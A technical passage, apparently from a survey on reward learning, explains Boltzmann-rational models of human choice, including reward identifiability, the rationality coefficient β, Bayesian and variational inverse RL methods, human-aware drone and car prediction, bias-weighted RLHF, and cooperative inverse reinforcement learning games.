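Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) also point out, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that when people compare two courses of action, their answers are more informative if they contain errors that follow the Boltzmann formula than if they are always correct. The error rate reveals how much better one option is than the other, while perfect answers reveal only the order.

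This advantage requires a lot of data and errors that follow the Boltzmann model exactly. After 100 passes, the estimated gap between straight and right has a standard error of about 0.4, and reducing this to 0.1 takes about 1,500 passes. Skalse and colleagues add that many other kinds of noise don't reveal the sizes of the gaps at all. For the person who slips uniformly at random half the time, the log-odds formula would give gaps of 1.39 and 0, whatever the true values of the three routes.

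### What unlimited data cannot settle

Since only the gaps between Q-values affect choices, one can add a number c(s) to every Q-value in state s, with a different number for each state, without changing any choice probability. Solving the Bellman equation for the reward gives

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

so the reward changes by c(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) c(s′). With Φ = −c, this is potential shaping, which replaces a reward function R with

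R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function of the state that is zero wherever the task ends. The person gains Φ when she enters a state and loses it when she leaves.

For example, let Φ be 3 at the midpoint of the left-hand corridor and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 1.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Junction to midpoint | −1 | 2 |
| Midpoint to door A | 3 | 0 |
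| Midpoint back to junction | −1 | −4 |

Under the original reward, she wants to reach door A and finds walking tiring. Under the shaped reward, she gets nothing from the last step to the door, but she enjoys entering the corridor and hates turning back. Turning left has a Q-value of 2 under both rewards. At the midpoint, the Q-value of going on is 2 higher than that of turning back under both (3 against 1 under the original, 0 against −2 under the shaped). The two reward functions predict the same behaviour at every β, so we cannot tell them apart by watching her in this building, however long we watch.

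Skalse and colleagues prove that if β is known, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, if a step leads to a dry or a wet patch of floor with equal probability, adding 5 to the reward for the dry patch and subtracting 5 from the reward for the wet one does not change what the person does. The same result holds for the soft-Q model. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also concludes that behaviour alone cannot resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, however rich the data are.

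The ambiguity does no harm if the robot only has to act in the same building, because all the remaining reward functions have the same best policies, but it can do serious harm if the building changes. Suppose the robot has learned the shaped reward and stored the 2 as a reward for turning left, not for arriving at the midpoint. Someone then closes the corridor with a barrier, so that anyone who turns left stays at the junction. The robot calculates that it will collect 2 each time it walks into the barrier, whereas under the original reward it would lose 1 each time.

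Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on the next state, then for every action whose transition probabilities change, the data from the old environment are compatible with any average reward in the new one. This is a serious problem for the argument that planners transfer better than cloned policies, at least when the planners have to learn the reward. In practice, restricting the reward functions a robot considers protects it from this problem. If it assumes that every length of corridor gives her the same negative reward and only a door gives her a positive one, it rules out the shaped reward in the table.

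Data from several environments also help. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show for the soft-Q model that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the same person in sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors. In the building, it would help to watch her after the corridor closes, because she would keep turning left if she really enjoyed it.

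### Avoiding the planning problem

PolicyWalk still has to solve a planning problem whenever a proposed reward changes the best policy, and a run may involve thousands of proposals.

The Bellman equation makes it much easier to compute rewards from Q-values than Q-values from rewards. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action's Q-value gives its reward, as in the formula above, with no iteration. ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore samples Q-values instead of rewards. It puts the Q-values into the softmax to get the likelihood, converts them into rewards to look up the prior, and multiplies the two, with a correction for the change of variables. Replacing the maximum with a softmax also makes the calculation differentiable, so the sampler can use the gradient of the posterior to make large moves that it is still likely to accept.

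Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on grids where an agent moves from square to square. The table gives the computing time, in seconds, per effective sample. The effective sample count is adjusted for the similarity between successive samples. The middle row shows a version of PolicyWalk that also uses gradients.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
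| PolicyWalk with slopes | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as the original method. Using slopes accounts for a factor of 13, and starting from Q-values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. The researchers compared the two methods' samples on the smallest grid and found no significant differences.

That grid also shows how ambiguous rewards can be. The expert always headed for a corner where the reward was 10 and the task ended. The posterior still included mildly negative rewards for the corner, because the expert might have gone there to escape even worse squares.

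ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. It took between 2 and 19 hours on three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft. AVRIL, an earlier method by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar, took one to five minutes but needed more demonstrations to match the expert.

Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, replaces exact sampling with a faster approximation. It approximates the posterior over Q-values as a multivariate normal distribution and trains a neural network to output the means, spreads and correlations. The Bellman equation then gives an approximate distribution over rewards. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions probable while keeping the distribution over rewards close to the prior.

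The researchers tested the approximation on 100 random grids of 64 squares each, giving the methods only five demonstrations of five steps. A 90% credible interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it for 90.1% of squares, ValueWalk's for 88.8% and AVRIL's for only 52.1%. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, policies based on the average reward scored 70.8 with QVIRL, 75.4 with ValueWalk and −22.2 with AVRIL.

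QVIRL also learned two Atari games from screen pixels, with 20 demonstrations of each. In Pong it scored 19.7, against 19.1 for behaviour cloning and 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that produces a single estimate without uncertainty. In Space Invaders QVIRL scored 701, behaviour cloning 597 and IQ-Learn 740. QVIRL's advantage over IQ-Learn is that it measures its own uncertainty, which a robot can use to choose what to ask. In the spacecraft task, QVIRL learned much faster when it picked the situations for the expert to demonstrate than when it got random ones.

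In all these tests of QVIRL, the expert was a program that chose actions using the softmax formula, and the learner knew its β. The results therefore show that the method can infer rewards from actions that follow the model, but they don't show that the model fits people.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of assuming the wrong β. They simulated experts with four values of β, from nearly random to nearly optimal, and trained QVIRL on each expert with each of the four values. They compared how much probability the expert and QVIRL gave to the optimal action. With little data, QVIRL did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. Overall, a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate, probably because a low β makes each action weaker evidence, so QVIRL draws less confident conclusions from a few demonstrations. The researchers compared choice probabilities,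 so the results don't show how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones.

### Comparisons, corrections and the off switch

People reveal what they want in other ways than by doing the task themselves. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many of these as Boltzmann-rational choices:

P(c|R) = exp(βR(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(βR(ψ(c′)))

Here c is what the person did, and the sum runs over everything she could have done. The grounding function ψ maps each option to a robot trajectory, because the reward function can score a trajectory but not a push or a word. To use a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify the set of options and the grounding function.

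- In a comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks one. The options are the two trajectories, and no translation is needed. If one is worth 1 more than the other, she picks it with probability 0.731 at β = 1.
- In a correction, she pushes a moving robot arm. The options are all the pushes that she could have given. The grounding bends the robot's planned path smoothly so that it passes through the point to which she pushed the arm.
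- When she switches the robot off, the alternative is to do nothing. Switching off translates into the path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing translates into the rest of the planned path. The robot can infer that what it was about to do was probably worse than stopping.

Demonstrations fit the same scheme, with the person choosing among all possible trajectories. This gives the trajectory model, though Jeon and colleagues note that one can use Q-values instead.

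Because all the formulas have the same form, the robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own β. This assumes that the signals are independent given the reward. That may not hold if, for example, a person switches the robot off because it ignored her last three pushes. The robot can also work out which kind of feedback would be most informative. In the simulations of Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at the start, and comparisons became more informative later, when only details remained uncertain.

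Comparisons can also distinguish between reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well. Skalse and colleagues show that Boltzmann-rational comparisons between arbitrary pieces of trajectories determine the reward of every possible step. In the shaping example, the robot could ask the person to choose between walking to the midpoint of the corridor and not moving at all. At β = 1, she would choose the walk with probability 0.269 under the original reward and 0.881 under the shaped one. Comparing complete walks from the junction to the door would not distinguish the two rewards, because shaping does not change the total reward of those walks.

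The weak point of the scheme is the set of options, which the designer often has to guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferences worse. Suppose a person guides a robot arm around the left side of a vase because a stiff joint keeps her from moving it right. If the robot counts the right-hand paths among her options, it will infer that she prefers the left.

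## What does the rationality coefficient measure, and how is it set?

The rationality coefficient β measures how closely a person's choices follow a particular reward function, but a value such as β = 1 can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, every Q-value doubles, so halving β at the same time leaves β × Q and the choice probabilities unchanged. This also holds for soft Q-values, because the entropy bonus is proportional to 1/β and therefore doubles when β is halved.

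Choices therefore identify only the product of β and the reward scale. In the corridor example from the previous section, an observer could not tell someone who mildly dislikes walking and chooses carefully from someone who hates walking and chooses carelessly, no matter how many walks they saw. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers the rewards of players in competitive games, points out that assuming the wrong coefficient biases the scale of the inferred rewards. A robot that assumes β = 3 for a person whose β is 1 will infer costs a third of their true size. This error is harmless if the robot only has to find her best route, but it matters if the robot has to weigh her effort against its own battery or another person's time.

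The axioms of Pitis don't settle the matter either, because they leave both β and the unit of utility open.

### Fixing the scale

Researchers usually fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers from pairwise comparisons how a person weighs several kinds of reward, and requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. If her choices show that β times the weight is 3 for speed and 1 for quiet, then β must be 4 and the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The comparisons must also vary enough to separate the weights. If an option's advantage in speed always equals its advantage in quiet, the total of 4 can be inferred from her choices, but not how it divides between speed and quiet.

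*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) instead scales the weight vector to length 1. The same person then has a β of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, and weights of 0.95 and 0.32. Because the same behaviour can give different values of β, comparing values from two papers requires checking how each one scales its rewards.

Both conventions use β to represent all differences in how strongly people care. Someone who barely cares which option she gets is assigned a low β, just like someone who cares a lot but chooses badly.

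A physical unit can also fix the scale of the rewards. In the drone study by Fisac and colleagues, rewards are distances in metres. The highest β they used, 10, would have been 0.1 if they had measured in centimetres.

### Skill, noise or confidence

β is often read as a measure of the person's skill. On this reading, β is a property of the person and should rise with practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe Boltzmann rationality as a model of someone's inability to optimise her true reward. They note that a β that grows without limit could represent someone who explores at first and later settles on the best action. Pitis proves that the average reward of an agent using soft Q-values never falls as β rises, which fits this reading. But the result applies only to the agent's own rewards, so a skilled person with different aims would look unskilled to a robot that had the wrong reward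 function.

Skill may also depend on effort. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person a separate β and suggests that people with different levels of rationality might adjust how long they think.

A second interpretation is that β describes how noisy a particular type of feedback is. The same person might nearly always pick the better of two videos of a robot arm but steer the arm badly with a joystick. A model of her would then need a high β for comparisons and a low β for demonstrations, even though her skill at judging and her preferences are the same in both cases.

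Fisac and colleagues interpret β as the robot's confidence in its model of a person. A low value means the model explains the person's movements badly, perhaps because the person can see something the robot can't.

The formula is the same under all three readings, and the robot can't tell from a single sidestep which one applies. But it should respond differently to each. If she is unskilled, it should expect more mistakes from her everywhere. If the joystick is the problem, it should ask her a question instead of having her steer. If its model is wrong, it should be cautious now and try to improve the model.

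### Updating β while someone walks

The robot can estimate β the same way it estimates a person's goal. In the model used by Fisac and colleagues, Q-values are based on straight-line distances, and the robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale. It uses few values because it has to update their probabilities after each movement, while the person is walking.

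In the example of the junction with one door, the robot knows that the person wants door A and considers β = 0, 1 and 3 equally likely. She turns right, into the dead end.

| β | Probability before | Probability of "right" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.783 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The robot predicts her choice at a similar junction by averaging the predictions made under each of the three values, weighted by the values' probabilities. Before her wrong turn, it gave a left turn a probability of 0.65. Now it gives 0.41, not far above the 0.33 expected of a walker who chooses at random.

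The robot's prediction recovers more slowly than it dropped. Even if she turns left every time, it takes five left turns for the prediction to rise above 0.65 again. This slow recovery is reasonable if β is a fixed trait of hers, but not if she was briefly distracted or stepped around something on the floor.

Fisac and colleagues therefore have the robot give less weight to old evidence. Between observations, the robot moves its probabilities slightly back towards equality, which amounts to assuming that β may have changed. If the robot at the junction mixes in 10% of the original equal probabilities after every observation, three left turns are enough instead of five. But the robot can then never become fully confident, however predictable she is.

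### The quadcopter tests

The simulated drone, a small quadcopter, had to cross a flight area 3.66 metres wide while a person walked through it. The planner limited the drone to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the person walked at about 1 metre per second, so the drone had to move out of her way early. The planner rejected any position where the probability of a collision at that moment was above 1%, allowing for the worst error the drone could make in following its plan.

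The collision risk over the whole flight can exceed this 1% threshold. If the risk is 0.8% at each of three moments, the chance of a collision at at least one of them can be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.4%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic and rely on the drone to replan constantly as new observations come in.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system, then replayed the walks to the simulated drone. They compared the drone that updated β with two that kept it fixed, at 0.05 and at 10. For a walker five metres from her goal, a one-metre step towards it is only 1.06 times as likely as a one-metre step sideways when β = 0.05, but about 59,000 times as likely when β = 10.

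The people walked in three settings:

- In the first, they went straight to a goal that the drone knew. All three drones did about equally well, both in travel time and in how much distance they kept.
- In the second, people had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model. The drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed further from people than the other two did and also reached its destination sooner.
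- In the third, people walked to two known goals and then to one that the drone didn't know about. The three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster than the others.

Surprisingly, the drone with β = 0.05 came closer to people in the coffee setting, even though the lowest β should make a drone the most careful. One possible reason is that a very low β spreads the walker's predicted position in all directions. The place where she is heading then gets little more probability than the floor behind her, and that probability may fall below the 1% threshold.

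The results support updating β over fixing it at either extreme, but not over fixing it at a sensible value such as 1, which Fisac and colleagues didn't test. The walkers also couldn't react to the drone, because the test used recordings of them.

### Applying the idea to learned predictors

Later work has used the same idea without the softmax formula. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied it to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how other cars will steer and accelerate. The network outputs a normal distribution, and they divide its variance by β. At β = 1, the car uses the prediction unchanged. At their minimum β of 0.03, the standard deviation is 5.8 times as large.

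β can take any value between these limits, but the car doesn't keep a probability for every value. It only compares how well the two endpoints explain what the other driver just did, and then uses their average, weighted by their probabilities. If both are equally likely, β is 0.515. Gradual changes in β avoid the sudden jumps in predictions that can occur when a robot switches between a few fixed values.

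The car also needs the set of places the other driver could reach in the next three seconds, which changes whenever β does. Recomputing this set on the road would be too slow, so Nakamura and Bansal trained a second network in advance to give it for any steering and acceleration limits within the network's training range. Checking for a possible collision then takes about 4 milliseconds.

They tested the method in simulation on two scenes from a driving dataset. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane while the automated car approaches at 21 metres per second. With the updated β, the car detects the danger 52 metres before the stop line and brakes smoothly. With the raw predictions, it detects the danger at 10 metres. It needs 22 metres to stop even at full braking, so it ends up in the middle of the intersection and hits the other car. In the other scene, a driver fails to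 yield at a stop sign. The car detects the danger at 48 metres with the updated β and at 6 metres without it, and again crashes only without the update.

The researchers chose these two scenes because such manoeuvres were rare in the dataset, and tuned the minimum β by hand on the same scenes. The tests therefore show that the method can prevent a crash when the predictor fails, but not how often it would make a car brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

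### When a wrong goal looks like carelessness

Lowering β keeps a robot from trusting a bad prediction but doesn't give it a better one. If the person at the junction turned right because she wants door B, a robot that knows only about door A wrongly takes her turn as evidence of a lower β. It now expects her to turn right again with probability 0.28. That probability can't rise above one in three, even if she turns right a hundred times, because β can't go below 0, where all three actions are equally likely. So no value of β can represent someone who reliably chooses what the robot considers the worst option.

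If the robot includes door B as a possible goal, with Q-values of 0 for left, 1 for straight and 2 for right, it learns much more from the same observation. It starts with six equally likely combinations of goal and β. After one right turn, it assigns door B a probability of 0.82 and predicts another right turn with probability 0.66.

Fisac and colleagues use such joint estimates when there are only a few possible goals. β then drops mainly when none of the listed goals explains what the person is doing. They also suggest that the robot re-estimate the other parts of its model when β drops.

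How much the confusion matters depends on the robot's task. A drone only has to stay out of the way, so a vague prediction is often good enough. The confusion is a much bigger problem for a robot meant to help her, because it has to learn what she wants. At β = 0, every reward function gives every action the same probability, so her actions contain no information about what she wants. If the robot attributes her behaviour to carelessness, it stops learning from the actions it should have used to learn about door B.

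### Choosing a value by hand or by calibration

According to Ghosal and colleagues, earlier research on reward learning typically left β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or used one value for all kinds of feedback. Leaving β out still makes an assumption about how careful the person is, because whether β = 1 describes a careful or a careless person depends entirely on the units of reward.

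Researchers can instead estimate β by giving a person a known reward function and asking her to act on it. Knowing the rewards removes the scale problem, so the robot can choose the β that makes her actions most probable. At that value, the model's predicted average reward per choice equals the average she actually obtained. If someone told to reach door A turns left nine times and goes straight once, the average Q-value of her choices is 1.9, and the best-fitting β is about 2.4. If she turned left all ten times, the estimate would be infinite, so a short calibration can lead the robot to model a careful person as one who never makes mistakes.

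Ghosal and colleagues tested this on grids of 100 squares in four colours, where a reward function assigns a value to each colour. The robot considered 1,000 possible reward functions and learned from demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. For each kind of feedback, it estimated β from five responses to each of four known reward functions, then used five more responses to infer an unknown reward function. When simulated people followed the Boltzmann model but made many mistakes, the robot's inferences were much better with the estimated β than with β = 1, and nearly as good as with the true β. As in the QVIRL experiment, underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. The appendices report average errors in β of about 0.05 for all three kinds of feedback.

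An estimated β can also partly compensate for systematic errors. The researchers simulated people who undervalued the future and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the robot acts as well as it would with the true reward function and 1 means it does no better than random behaviour. Average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the estimated β, and 0.05 when the robot knew the exact biases.

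The noise level of these simulated people was 1, so the estimate of β improved the inference by moving away from the true value. It measured how poorly the Boltzmann model described them, which is closer to the confidence reading than to skill. Estimating β didn't help with people who were too optimistic about chance events. Their best-fitting value varied much more from one reward function to another, so a calibration on one task was a poor guide to the next.

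β also affects what the robot should ask. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when people were highly rational, but comparisons were more informative when people made many mistakes, even if β was the same for both. A careless demonstrator can wander off in many uninformative directions, whereas a comparison limits her to two well-chosen options. Starting with demonstrations and switching to comparisons later, as in the simulations of Jeon and colleagues, is therefore not always best.

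Ghosal and colleagues had seven users give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They made the controls slippery so that demonstrations would be difficult. For each reward function, the robot used the other four to estimate β. This improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. Seven people is a small sample, and an interface designed to be hard favours a method that accounts for difficulty. Still, the experiment shows convincingly that the same value of β shouldn't be used for both demonstrations and comparisons.

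The method also requires people to act on a reward function that isn't their own. This is easy with coloured squares but hard with, say, how close a robot should come to their face. Ghosal and colleagues mention that one could estimate β from ordinary behaviour by averaging over the unknown rewards, but then the scale again has to come from a convention.

### A different β for each state

A single β can't describe someone who finds her way easily at signposted junctions but gets lost in an unmarked side passage. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes to make β a function of the state. In his version of the trajectory model, the probability of a trajectory is

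P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ_s β(s)R(s))

where the sum runs over the states that the trajectory visits. The scale problem now returns in every state, because the formula contains only the product β(s)R(s). A corridor that someone avoids half-heartedly might be slightly unpleasant, or very unpleasant but confusing. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who have the same reward function but different strengths. This could work in a game where everyone has the same instructions, but hardly for people crossing a station.

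In this formula, a low β(s) shrinks the penalty for being in a state instead of making the choices there more random. If a corridor is both confusing and tiring, the confusion lowers β(s), which reduces the penalty for tiredness, so the model predicts that people will use the corridor more. Applying a separate β to the softmax at each decision would avoid this.

Lerner's program recovered the β and reward parameters that had generated simulated behaviour in a small grid world. He writes that he didn't run the planned experiments with human data from a cooperative cooking game, so the idea remains untested on people.

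### A different β for each feature

Someone who guides a robot arm with a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to stay away from a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature of the task its own β:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(ξ))

φ_i is the amount of feature i in the trajectory, and θ_i is how much the person cares about it. If she pays no attention to the laptop, β_i is 0 and her movements contain no information about θ_i. The robot can't tell from her demonstrations whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

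In one method, the robot first looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep the features they attend to within a narrow range. It judges the variation by comparing it with simulated demonstrators who either did or didn't attend to that feature. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then says which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. If that feature is the laptop, the robot combines the two sets by assigning the laptop a low β in the first and a high β in the second, and does the reverse for the other features.

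Merker and colleagues tested the requests on 12 people with a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, participants got no guidance, watched the robot perform the task as it had learned it so far, or were told which feature the robot was uncertain about. Naming the feature improved the robot's reward function by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best trajectories in the test set. The reward function got slightly worse when participants got no guidance (−0.018) or watched the robot (−0.016). The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

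Most of this advantage seems to have come from the choice of β. In the main comparison, the robot used separate β values only when it had named a feature, because otherwise it had no reason to assume that people were attending to that feature. Without separate values, the new demonstrations made the reward function worse in this condition too (−0.017). When the robot used separate values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. People reported concentrating on the named feature, but the study doesn't establish that the request made their demonstrations more useful apart from the choice of β.

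The requests didn't reduce participants' reported workload. Only five of the twelve participants preferred them, and the same number preferred watching the robot. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so its ability to find neglected features has only been tested in simulation.

### Lowering β for choices that look biased

Companies train language models partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people repeatedly make the same error, the language model learns it too. For example, after reading a description of a politically active woman, most people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank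 teller.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. Another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a known bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D)))

where c is the level of suspicion at which β is one half, and k sets how steeply β falls around it. With c = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. If the better answer is worth 2 more, the model expects people to choose it 87% of the time in the first case but only 52% in the second. A suspicious choice is therefore weak evidence about the rewards.

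The judge evaluates both the question and the chosen answer. If a question misleads most people but one person avoids the error, her β therefore stays high, and the reward model can learn from her answer.

Horter and colleagues tested this on a large set of questions covering 29 biases. They simulated the human choices, with three biased choices for every correct one. After training, the language model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. With a fixed β, accuracy fell to about 1.7%. Setting β to 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 made no real difference, as expected, because changing β for every comparison at once mostly rescales the rewards and leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

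The method's accuracy depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. A judge that discounts every choice it considers wrong is also close to choosing the answers itself, and the comparisons with fixed and random β don't show how much the simulated human choices added to its verdicts.

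With real people, it would also be unclear whether the person or the language model was right. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what someone says she prefers risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long established that people choose less rationally. This defence is strongest for errors of logic, like the one about the bank teller. It is weaker for some other items on their list, such as continuing a project because of what one has already spent on it, since a person may have reasons for finishing it that the language model doesn't know about.

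## What if the person responds to the robot?

In the prediction method described earlier, the robot computes the person's Q-values as if it weren't there. This can work for a pedestrian who ignores a drone. It fails when the person and the robot work together, because the value of the person's action then depends on what the robot does next. Someone cooking with a robot gains nothing by preparing tomatoes for a soup if the robot responds by making a sandwich. The robot therefore has to know its own plan to predict the person's action, but it needs that prediction to choose a good plan.

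### A game in which only the human knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a human and a robot, called a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game or an assistance game. The game resembles an MDP in which both players act. Both see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The reward function depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ.

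The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, so when it sees her make coffee, it learns to bring her coffee rather than to seek coffee for itself. Nobody has to tell the players to teach or to learn, because teaching and learning both raise the reward the players share.

Malik and colleagues illustrate this with a cooking game. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and she can't tell the robot which. In each round, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise.

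In the best joint solution, the robot starts with meat. If the person wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, and if she wants a sandwich, she does nothing. Waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone, but here it shows the robot that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. Either way, two units remain, one for each player.

Now suppose she ignores the robot's need to learn and picks at random among the ingredients in her recipe. If she prepares bread, the probability that she wants a sandwich is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, so the robot may well make the wrong meal. In tests with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, this approach failed up to half the time, while the CIRL solution always produced the right meal.

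### Too many joint actions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a CIRL game can be turned into a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker that can't see part of the state. The decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator that doesn't know the recipe. In each round, it chooses an action for the robot and a rule for the human, such as "tomatoes if you want soup, nothing if you want a sandwich".

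If the human has |A_H| actions, the robot has |A_R| and there are |Θ| possible recipes, the coordinator has to choose among

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

joint actions. With three ingredients and the option of doing nothing, each player has four actions, so two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 joint actions. Ten recipes give more than four million.

### Predicting her from the robot's plan

Malik and colleagues avoid searching through the human's rules. A robot plan σ consists of an action a_R for this round and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each action a_H that the human might take. The algorithm works backwards from the last round, so when it evaluates σ, it has already evaluated every follow-up. It can therefore calculate what each of her actions is worth to her:

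Q_H(s,a_H,σ) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a_H,a_R) α_v(a_H)(s′)

Here s includes θ as well as the visible situation, and α with a plan as its subscript is the value of following that plan from a given state. If she chooses optimally, the modified Bellman update is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max_a_H Q_H(s,a_H,σ)

If she is Boltzmann-rational, an average over her possible actions, weighted by their softmax probabilities P(a_H|s,σ), replaces the maximum:

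α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_a_H P(a_H|s,σ) Q_H(s,a_H,σ)

This is the noisy-future version of Boltzmann rationality, because the values of the follow-up plans account for her later mistakes. Any other rule that turns her Q-values into probabilities would also work. The robot averages α_σ over its beliefs about θ and picks the plan with the highest average. At each step, it needs to consider only its own |A_R| actions, so 4 instead of 64 in the example.

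Suppose the cooking game lasts two rounds, the quantities must match the recipe exactly, and there is no discounting. The robot could plan to prepare meat and then respond to the person's first move as follows. The last two columns give the Q-value of her move if she makes no mistake in the second round.

| Her first move | Robot's response | She wants a sandwich | She wants soup |
|---|---|---|---|
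| Nothing | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Bread | Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

An optimal human succeeds with this plan whichever meal she wants. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 3, she picks the one action that completes the meal in the second round with probability 0.870, so each 1 in the table becomes 0.870. With these values, the softmax gives her a 0.819 probability of making a good first move if she wants a sandwich and 0.932 if she wants soup. The plan therefore succeeds 71% of the time when she wants a sandwich and 81% when she wants soup. The rate is higher for soup because two first moves lead to it.

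### Computing time

Malik and colleagues compared the standard and modified updates in an exact solver, using two ingredients. Each player then has three actions.

| Recipes | Joint actions in the standard method | Standard time | Modified time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

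The standard method slows down so sharply because a plan also needs a follow-up for each of the human's three actions. With three recipes, there are 81⁴, or about 43 million, possible two-round plans before the solver discards any. The modified update leaves only 3⁴ = 81. With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

The modified update also improved approximate solvers, which handled games with up to seven ingredients. These games are still tiny compared with the problems in a real kitchen. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), planning over the robot's beliefs is still too slow to do while a robot is operating, even with improvements of this kind.

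In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) reached a much larger scale by avoiding the circularity instead of solving it. Their assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the person has in mind. They first fix a model of the player, then train the assistant to work well with it. They don't recalculate the model when the assistant's plan changes.

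The best player model combined imitation of recorded players with planning, because models based on rewards alone predicted people poorly. Real participants needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than without it. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human.

### Simulated cooks and a small pilot

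Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the human is imperfect or the robot has the wrong model of her. In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, the human either acted as CIRL predicts, taking the robot's need to learn into account, or ignored that need. In each case, she was either rational or Boltzmann-rational. The table shows how often the pair made the right meal, depending on which of these four humans the robot was trained to expect.

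| Actual human | Expects CIRL, rational | Expects CIRL, Boltzmann | Expects ignoring, rational | Expects ignoring, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| CIRL, Boltzmann | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Ignores, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
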